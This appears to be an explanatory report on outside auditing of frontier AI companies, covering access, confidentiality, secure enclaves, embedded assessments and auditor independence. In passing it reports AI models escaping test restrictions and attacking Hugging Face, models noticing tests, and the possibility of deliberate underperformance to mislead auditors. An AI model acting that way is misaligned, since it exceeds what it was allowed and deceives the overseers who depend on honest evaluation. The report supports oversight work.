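The principle has a weakness because the access a question requires also depends on the company's honesty. Goyal's first task suggests that a bias audit needs little more than outputs, but the second shows that yes-or-no outputs alone cannot reveal whether the developer has swapped them. A hiring vendor could show the auditor a fairer version of its software than the one it sells. The auditor could guard against this without seeing the software's internals by sending the same CVs through an ordinary customer's account and comparing the results. A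 frontier model used only inside the company may have no such account, in which case the auditor would need logs or other internal records.

The access an auditor needs can also differ between models. In the lie-detection task, probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. A rule based on tests of Gemma would have given an auditor of Mistral too little access.

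If access is matched to the audit question, whoever chooses the question also controls the access. A developer could agree only to questions that can be answered from the system's outputs, then truthfully say that the auditor received everything the audit required. An agreement limited to the original question would also keep auditors from finding problems that nobody thought to ask about. Matching access to the question is still a reasonable starting point, provided that the auditor helps choose the question and can ask for more access when a result looks suspicious. If the developer refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion, as auditing standards already allow.

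## How can an auditor examine confidential material without exposing it?

A developer that gives an auditor deeper access has more to lose if the auditor is careless or someone breaks into the auditor's computers. The auditor also has secrets, mainly its unpublished test questions, so both parties' material needs protection.

| Material | How it could leak | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | An intruder copies them from the auditor's computers | The developer, and the public if thieves run the model without safeguards |
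| Training methods | An auditor that works for several developers passes on an idea | The developer, which loses its lead |
| Customer data | The auditor receives logs that contain names or medical details | The customers |
| Dangerous biological or cyber details | A report quotes working instructions that the model gave | The public |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | An attacker obtains the auditor's notes on a successful bypass | The developer and the public |
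| The auditor's test questions | The developer keeps them and later trains a model on them | The auditor, and everyone who relies on later scores |

Suppose an auditor has 200 unpublished questions about growing viruses and sends them through the developer's ordinary interface. The developer's computers then receive them in readable form. Even if the developer promises not to keep them, a mistake could put them into the training data for its next model, which might then score higher without being more capable. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in the training of about half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* argues that people have particularly neglected the evaluator's side of the problem.

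### RUSI's access–risk matrix

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has mapped the risks to developers in detail. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe seven threats:

- **Model theft:** someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model.
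- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for example by adding a backdoor.
- **Safety bypass:** someone tricks the model into ignoring its safeguards.
- **Accidental exposure:** a mistake makes sensitive material available.
- **Credential compromise:** someone steals an auditor's login.
- **Access persistence:** an auditor's account still works after the audit ends, and someone exploits it.

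The matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each threat. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access makes the harm easier. "Low" means it contributes only indirectly. A dash means there is no rating. The full version also rates weaponisation, the real-world harm that could follow, such as a cyberattack.

| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Stolen login | Lingering access |
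|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Settings, such as hidden instructions | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
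| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and software | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues draw four lessons from the matrix. Every type of access carries some risk. The ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous, and asking it questions and seeing test results are the least dangerous. Stolen logins and forgotten accounts make other threats worse, so every audit needs strict control of logins and accounts. Finally, different data helps attackers in different ways. Training data helps them rebuild a model, and test results help them find its weak points.

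Google supported the project. The ratings are based on three online workshops in late 2025, individual consultations, published research and reported incidents. The workshops and consultations involved 39 experts, including staff of AI developers. The researchers call the ratings indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of the real incidents they cite did not involve an outside evaluator. The closest case was in 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights soon appeared on a file-sharing network.

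The ratings describe how much an attacker would gain from a type of access, not how likely an attack is. For example, asking questions is rated "high" for safety bypass, although any customer can already try it. The matrix also has no column for the risk that a developer learns an auditor's secret questions. The project had a developer's support, which may have led it to pay more attention to developers' risks than to auditors', although it argues for making access safer rather than refusing it.

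### Rooms, devices and vetted staff

The simplest protection is to keep the material at the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues list measures that other industries use routinely, including supervised reading rooms, escorts, background screening and a ban on connecting outsiders' devices to the company's wireless network. Auditors can work through accounts that expire automatically and give access only to the files they need, with their activity logged. For tests of a model's internals, the developer can provide an interface that runs some white-box tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

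The developer and the auditor also sign non-disclosure agreements and set rules for the work. An agreement can deter a leak and entitle the developer to compensation, but it cannot remove a leaked file from the internet. Hurel and colleagues recommend adding a duty to destroy data after the audit and a deadline for telling the developer about any dangerous ability the auditor finds.

METR described its precautions in *How we protect confidential information* (2026). It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers who evaluate that model may see its answers. New staff practise handling awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them that even saying "we don't have access to that" or betting on a public prediction market can reveal something. Staff can reach most services only from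 approved devices, and software monitors the logs for suspicious activity.

An auditor can also write two reports, one for the developer and one for the public. In a biological assessment, the developer's report might list the laboratory steps that the model explained correctly, so that the developer can fix its safeguards. The public report would give the score, the method and the conclusion but leave out the steps.

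### The attacks on METR

Two incidents that METR disclosed in August 2026 show that attackers target auditors. In one, in March, a METR researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the server's software, which the researcher had built with AI, silently switched off the login page. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its key, the password that lets software use a developer's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in credits on public models. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use models heavily and the developer had supplied the credits free, so there was no bill or spending limit.

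In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems, tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. They used AI agents to automate much of the search for weaknesses. At about the same time, METR had accidentally left a database of unpublished data reachable through its public website. The database included some answers from sensitive models that should not have been stored there. The attackers briefly tried this route but apparently never discovered how to exploit it. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward.

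METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. This is its own account, although an outside security firm confirmed its findings about the March theft. An outside auditor had already examined METR's security controls for its *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025). Such a report covers the design of an organisation's controls on a given date, and it could not have prevented a researcher from later putting a key on a personal server. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public and internal systems, and tightened its rules on personal equipment.

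### Running a secret test on a secret model

Reading rooms and logs protect the developer's files but not the auditor's questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the usual choice, in which either the developer gives the auditor its model or the auditor gives the developer its test. OpenMined is a nonprofit that builds software to avoid this choice.

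The software relies on secure enclaves. An enclave is an isolated part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read it. Trask and colleagues describe a test in six steps:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a test. They can exchange dummy versions of the model and the questions to make sure that their code works together.
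2. One of them starts an enclave, perhaps at a cloud company. The only special power this gives the host is the ability to switch the enclave off.
3. As each layer of software loads, the enclave computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the fingerprints with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it.
4. Both parties check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those of the software they expect.
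5. Each party uploads its encrypted files and approves the code that will run. Either may hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype in which the enclave publishes the audit result in a public log, along with the fingerprints of the model and the test. If the developer later runs its product in an enclave too, that enclave can prove to each user that the product uses the model the auditor tested.

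They tried the prototype on a small version of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, with 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The table compares the enclave with ordinary computers. A token is a word or part of a word.

| | Enclave on four processor cores | Four cores without an enclave | Graphics chip without an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
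| Accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

By these figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of the ordinary processor, not the enclave. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, and most of the delay came from running without a graphics chip. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, which probably explains part of its lower accuracy. An auditor would have tested a slightly weaker model than the original.

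Some graphics chips now support enclaves. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of less than 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. It adds that designers have achieved such speeds partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks.

The human steps in a confidential evaluation now take longer than the computing. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, which used an old public model and five test questions in place of real secrets. Approving and running the test took 28 minutes, but only 71 seconds of that was spent moving the files and running the test.

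That August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first such test in which both sides had real secrets. AVERI, the institute that promotes frontier audits, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions that no model had seen before, about weapons, cyberattacks and other harms. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

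AVERI still had to trust Google in several ways. Some of Google's code stayed hidden because rewriting it with open functions would have taken too much work, so AVERI could not fully check what that code did with its questions. Google also owned the computers, and its services signed and verified the proof of which software was running on them. An enclave is meant to keep secrets from the computers' owner, but an independent cloud company would be a better host because Google was also the developer AVERI wanted to hide its questions from.

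### Proofs that do not depend on a trusted chip

Cryptographic proofs can remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. When the auditor sends a question, the developer returns the answer with a proof that those weights produced it. The auditor can check the proof without learning the weights, which makes it a zero-knowledge proof. This basic form does not hide the auditor's question from the developer.

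Such proofs have been far too slow for frontier models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 44 minutes for each token from a model with 7 billion weights. For another system, it gives an estimate of 23 days to prepare commitments and 18 days to prove a single answer of 2,000 tokens. Newer designs cut some of this work. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to its released weights once and reuses that commitment in later audits.

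*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method, in which the developer commits to a record of the whole calculation and the auditor checks selected parts of it. Making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to produce a full proof with an older system. But the method provides less secrecy and certainty, because the auditor sees some of the weights and leaves most of the calculation unchecked.

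### What a signed result cannot prove

An enclave or a cryptographic proof can show that a particular model gave particular answers, but not that the developer chose the right model. A developer could submit one version and keep a more dangerous one for internal use, and every signature would still be valid. The prototype's check for users would detect a swapped model in a public product, but an auditor would still need internal records to find a model that the company never releases.

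The enclave will also certify a misleading score if the questions are poor or if the model detects the test and deliberately underperforms. An auditor who has to get each piece of code approved will find it hard to follow up a surprising answer.

The hardware can leak information through side channels, such as how long a calculation takes. The UK government's call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, seeks better protection against these leaks. The largest models also run on many chips at once, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a trusted result from a single chip may reveal little to an auditor.

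### When does security become a pretext?

The attacks on METR give developers good reason to require approved devices, expiring keys and spending limits. They give little reason to refuse an auditor a supervised room at the developer's offices, because the files would never be on the auditor's network for an intruder to copy. Charnock and colleagues, like Casper's group, think safeguards can probably reduce the security risks of deeper access.

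A security objection is more convincing if the developer can name the leak it fears and offer a safer way to answer the auditor's question. For instance, a developer that won't let an auditor download customer logs could let the auditor search them on site with the names removed. The objection is weaker if the developer already gives similar material to ordinary suppliers. Hurel and colleagues mention an Anthropic contractor that left guidance for training the company's models in an online folder anyone could open.

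Keeping an auditor's conclusions secret is harder to justify than keeping raw material secret, because a thief would gain little from learning that an auditor thought the safety tests were too weak. A confidentiality agreement that covers everything, as METR's early ones did, mainly protects the developer from criticism.

Security rules can also exclude auditors who can't afford to meet them. Hurel and colleagues would require every evaluator to undergo a security assessment before getting access. That is reasonable for a team that handles unreleased frontier models, but the same requirement could shut out a small firm that only needs a hiring tool's shortlisting results with the applicants' names removed.

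A developer could use an enclave as an excuse to withhold other evidence. The developer might offer a sealed test, point to the enclave's strong security, and then refuse to share logs or let the auditor interview staff.

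## What rules should govern auditors working inside an AI company?

An auditor who works in a developer's offices can see material that the developer would never let out of the company, but the developer controls the building, the computers and the staff. METR had tried this arrangement twice by August 2026, once at Anthropic and once, with Redwood Research, at OpenAI. Both visits were short and had a narrow purpose.

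In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them, according to the pledge as reproduced in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Amodei wanted every frontier developer to do the same, and pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) records general support from Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

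Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, they pledged in it to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. If that description is accurate, the pledge is weaker than Amodei's or Altman's, because a company could keep it without giving anyone employee-like access.

On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, with five minimum conditions for credible embedded work:

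- **Independence:** evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. No frontier developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes payment depend on their findings.
- **Different viewpoints:** each developer brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree.
- **Transparency:** evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms after a time-limited redaction process, and can speak to the company's board without going through management.
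- **Protection from retaliation:** evaluators have reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits and can count on funding after an unflattering report.
- **Access:** evaluators can use the same systems, data, tools and rooms as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff candidly and one to one.

The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several others head organisations that could do this work, which gives them an interest in generous terms.

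GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, published Charnock's paper three days later. Charnock also led the earlier study that graded access in three levels. The new paper divides the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions: what auditors examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms they work under, what they publish, and who hears their most serious concerns.

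### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had begun work at its offices. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The fullest accounts of OpenAI's terms are Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the extracts from OpenAI and Apollo collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In the table, a dash means the term is not established.

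| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | – | – | – |
| Length | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
| Access | Employee-like, with Anthropic's equipment and internal tools | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Checkpoints and records from one large training run | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Models' internal computations |
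| Payment | None, but free use of models | – | None | None; OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace | – |
| Who approves the auditor's staff | – | – | – | OpenAI | – |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can redact confidential information | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
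| What the auditor may not publish | Anything Anthropic redacts | What staff say, unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently | – | Results about internal-only models | – |
| Who hears disputes | – | – | – | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and a board committee | – |

The parties may still have a rule where a dash appears. OpenAI's announcement has headings on attestation, disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods that apply to the whole programme.

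### What should auditors examine, and how?

Charnock and colleagues recommend that auditors start with the developer's own use of AI, because companies increasingly give their most capable models important internal work before outsiders have tested them. Auditors would check whether the company's monitoring detects harmful behaviour by AI agents, whether security controls keep those agents within their permitted tasks, and whether the models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intend.

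There is a strong case for examining alignment during training, because a finished model may show no trace of a problem that was visible earlier. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under test rose from 2% to more than 20% during training. A company's own tests can also miss problems. Anthropic's automated tests did not find severe misalignment in an experimental version of Claude, although it readily took part in a simulated attack on Hugging Face.

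OpenAI's four pilots mostly concern alignment and monitoring. Apollo will examine whether training gives models a reason to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has already happened inside OpenAI, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a task to score well). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of how well OpenAI's monitoring works.

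None of the four seems to focus on security controls for internal agents, although OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face after escaping the restrictions on a test. As of September, Charnock and colleagues knew of no one who had tried assessing these controls. They expect developers to hesitate over such an assessment, because details of the controls would help an attacker.

To gather information, auditors need access to systems, documents and staff. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood asked OpenAI's staff how they had assembled the data and then requested a fuller set of transcripts. Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer should provide any further information auditors request unless it gives them a specific reason for refusing. Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, by contrast, Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

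That difference will matter most when an auditor notices something outside the original plan. For example, METR will set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI has chosen, but a suspicious result might give it reason to examine an earlier run. Under Charnock's rule, OpenAI would have to explain why METR couldn't see that run.

Auditors need sound methods as well as access. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

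### How long should auditors stay, and when should they come?

Auditors can stay for a fixed period, extend their stay if they find something, or remain continuously. Charnock and colleagues favour continuous assessment because developers change their models, tools and permissions all the time. Auditors already inside can also begin investigating an incident sooner, since they know the systems and have signed the necessary agreements. Until continuous assessment is feasible, Charnock and colleagues recommend regular visits of flexible length, with extra visits after a serious incident or a major change.

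METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to this. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce have fixed lengths, which lets a small nonprofit plan its staffing, but the developer can make a risky change unobserved once the pilot ends. Slow answers are also a problem in a short pilot. Transluce's six weeks run from early December to mid-January, over the holidays, so waiting a week for a document would use up a sixth of the pilot.

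The developer can also influence the findings by choosing when an assessment starts. Auditors who arrived unannounced, as food and banking inspectors sometimes do, would see how the company normally works. No arrangement at Anthropic or OpenAI is known to give auditors the right to make unannounced visits. Such visits would be more useful for checking documents and security practices than for testing models, since a company can tidy its records before a visit more easily than it can retrain a model.

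### Which people may do the work?

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team before the pilot and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Developers have good reasons to vet people who will handle unreleased models. States must likewise consent to individual nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to protect industrial secrets. But a company could use this power to keep out a researcher who had criticised it. Transluce could guard against this by publishing how many people OpenAI rejected and on which of the three grounds.

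Charnock and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods, mainly to stop auditors from taking a developer's secrets to a competitor. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar rule for AI auditors would also protect their judgement, because they would not be hoping for a job offer from the company under review. The METR evaluator who discussed a job at Anthropic during an assessment shows why such a rule would be useful. OpenAI has included cooling-off periods in its protocols, but their length is unclear.

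Payment is less of a problem at METR and Transluce. Neither accepts any for this work, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* and Transluce's announcement.

Goodfire fits the Frontier Model Forum's conditions least well. OpenAI expects its own researchers to be the main audience for Goodfire's findings, which they will use to debug training and improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to what the Forum calls supplementation than to an audit. Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire could not have counted as an independent evaluator if OpenAI had bought it.

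### What may auditors publish?

OpenAI's terms have improved in the past year. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) printed extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Those contracts required OpenAI's written approval for publication and kept their terms confidential. Transluce now has editorial control of its report and has published its main terms. Apollo can also publicly explain its conditions and limits, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency" and treats as essential to the pilot.

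Charnock and colleagues set a higher standard, calling for a detailed report at least every quarter. The report would cover the evidence, the uncertainties and any recommendations the developer had not yet acted on. The developer would then publish a response, with a plan for the recommendations it accepted.

#### Redactions and delays

A developer can't reasonably let auditors publish its training methods or a working attack on its safeguards, but it may define sensitive information too broadly. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any "non-public information", which could cover almost everything an auditor learns at the company. The Forum would allow redactions only to protect critical interests, and Apollo's agreement prohibits redactions requested only because a finding is unfavourable.

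The terms at Anthropic show how much can depend on the definition. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR's team can publish its conclusions without a veto. But Anthropic's right to redact anything non-public let it remove most of the key evidence from the report METR published in November.

Developers also want time before publication to fix the problems auditors find. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles include time to fix what assessors find. Security researchers already allow time for repairs, since an attacker could use a published flaw before anyone fixed it. This risk is rarely a reason to delay an auditor's overall conclusions. A fixed deadline would prevent the company from postponing an unwelcome report by prolonging the repair.

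Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses as a way to encourage nervous companies to take part. These clauses could let a developer withdraw before the auditor publishes. An unconditional exit clause would defeat much of the audit's purpose, since the company would be most tempted to leave after a bad finding. If a developer insists on one, the auditor should at least keep the right to announce that the company withdrew and when.

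#### Conversations with staff

Under OpenAI's most unusual rule, Apollo may publish information from its discussions with employees only if OpenAI provides an attestation (a formal statement that the information is true) or Apollo can confirm it independently.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a team skipped a planned alignment test to meet a deadline. Apollo can check the records for the test and publish what it finds there. If there are no records, it can ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it presumably can't repeat what the engineer said.

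The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken or out of date, and a casual remark over lunch is poor evidence for a public report. But auditors in other fields deal with this by looking for a second source, which Apollo could do without the rule. OpenAI may also learn from the request for an attestation which employee talked, if only a few people knew about the skipped test.

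OpenAI has also approved only certain employees to speak with Apollo. If anyone else approaches the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee worried about a manager's decision therefore has no confidential way to tell Apollo. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak with people it has not yet approved.

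#### Models that only the company uses

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. If the internal model deceived testers in 8% of conversations and a released model did so in 1%, the public would learn only the second figure. The restriction covers the models for which embedded assessments are most useful, because outsiders can't test them any other way.

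OpenAI's earlier contracts similarly treated a model's outputs as confidential if OpenAI had not released the model by the proposed publication date. A tester could therefore wait for the release before publishing them. It is unclear whether Transluce can do the same, and waiting would not help with a model that OpenAI never releases. A compromise would be to let auditors publish a conclusion about whether the risk was acceptable without naming the model or describing its abilities.

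#### Refusals

Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This may be the most useful of the published terms for readers, because an auditor that receives nine of the ten sets of records it requested has done a different assessment from one that receives two, even if both reach the same verdict. The right to report refusals also gives OpenAI a reason to hesitate before refusing, although the only penalty is embarrassment.

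### Who hears an auditor's most serious concerns?

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Disagreements about access or redaction go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. Transluce can approach the committee directly if this process fails.

This partly makes up for the limits on publication. Committee members can read the results about internal-only models and compare the full report with the public one, so they would notice if the company had redacted something merely because it was embarrassing. But the committee is part of the organisation it oversees, and outsiders would not know whether it had acted on a warning.

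Charnock and colleagues propose that one senior employee be formally accountable for responding to the auditor, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body. At Anthropic, that body could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust, though it is not established whether METR can take a concern to it. They also propose that, as embedded assessments mature, auditors go to a government body if the company's own overseers fail to deal with a particularly serious problem.

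### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics quickly compared the pilots with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access. She said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages would show auditors what staff tell one another when no outsider is asking. Von Arx added that talking with staff helps auditors find their blind spots.

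Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to hold them and the assessors are credible, but judged that they did not meet Altman's pledge of 12 September. OpenAI did not mention that pledge and presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was retreating to the Accord's weaker commitments, but hoped the pilots would lead to something fuller.

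OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and expects a more complete assessment in early 2027, with details still to be settled. Apollo Research calls its project a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations and describes its access as scoped. These statements show that the two pilots do not provide what Altman promised. The pilots could still be a sensible first step, because both sides have to learn how to work together, but OpenAI has not set a date for the full version.

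Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it had too few staff, lacked independence, and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, and it applies equally to OpenAI's assessors.

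### The dismissals at OpenAI

Between Altman's pledge and the start of the pilots, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly shared confidential company information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 1 October relayed in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation.

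OpenAI said three researchers had violated its protocols for sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). In a statement on 9 October, the company said an internal investigation had confirmed the violations and found a "significant breach of trust", EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reported.

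The researchers gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety overseers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs, and denied leaking information to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Each described a different situation:

- Korbak worked closely with outside investigators while OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation, and tried to follow the rules as they stood.
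- Balesni was negotiating commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material, kept a manager informed, and understood that senior leaders supported the work.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to end that access, but it failed to do so. Wang then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

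These accounts are detailed, but they come from people defending their own conduct, and OpenAI's evidence is not public. An outsider can't tell whether the company punished legitimate cooperation or a real breach. Even if there was a breach, OpenAI's rules may have been too vague for staff to follow.

Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or give auditors much less access. Those fears were only partly realized. METR is among the four assessors, but the access is narrower than Altman promised. After the announcement, Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" on X. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals exposed the risks of leaving companies to police themselves.

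### What protects an auditor from retaliation?

Auditors can depend on a protection only if the company can't take that protection away after a bad report. Refusing the company's money is one such protection. METR and Transluce take no fee from OpenAI, so OpenAI has no fee to cut off. Delivering the full report to the board committee also helps, because executives then can't suppress the findings entirely by redacting the public version.

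Written rights to publish are the next best protection. Transluce can disclose refused access and redactions that affected its conclusions, so OpenAI would apparently have to break the agreement to prevent this. A small nonprofit might still hesitate to fight a much larger company in court. The Forum wants auditors to have a promise that the company won't sue over an unflattering report, but the published terms of Transluce's pilot include no such promise from OpenAI.

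Most of the rest depends on goodwill. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce more access, and the larger assessment in 2027 is only an intention. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can end the arrangement, if Gyges is right. A notice period would reduce that threat, especially if the auditor kept its access during that period and could publish a final report with the company's reason for ending the work.

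Taking part in a voluntary assessment also carries a legal risk, because courts can order auditors to hand over their records. A US judge, for example, made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues warn that cautious companies may therefore avoid voluntary assessments, since refusing one carries no such risk. They suggest that auditors promise to tell the developer about any demand for records, where the law allows, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

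Employees who help auditors may need protection more than the auditors do. METR's researchers can go back to their own employer after a dispute, whereas an OpenAI engineer who answers their questions could be fired. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The agreement with each auditor could list what employees may share and protect anyone who gives an authorised auditor relevant information in good faith. Without such rules, employees will have reason to withhold information even when an auditor is entitled to ask for it.

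## How does an auditor test an AI system?

An auditor with enough access still has to design a test whose result supports a clear conclusion. Two guides from 2026 describe how. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the work of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It advises outside evaluators who run existing sets of questions and have software grade the answers. It does not cover red teaming, AI agents or tests of how a model tends to behave, although many of its practices also apply to agents.

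OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is a developer's advice to evaluators, mostly about testing agents. OpenAI asks those who test its models' abilities to include a run with Codex, its own coding software. Tests that bring out its models' best performance benefit OpenAI commercially, but they also make dangerous abilities easier to find.

### From a claim to a result

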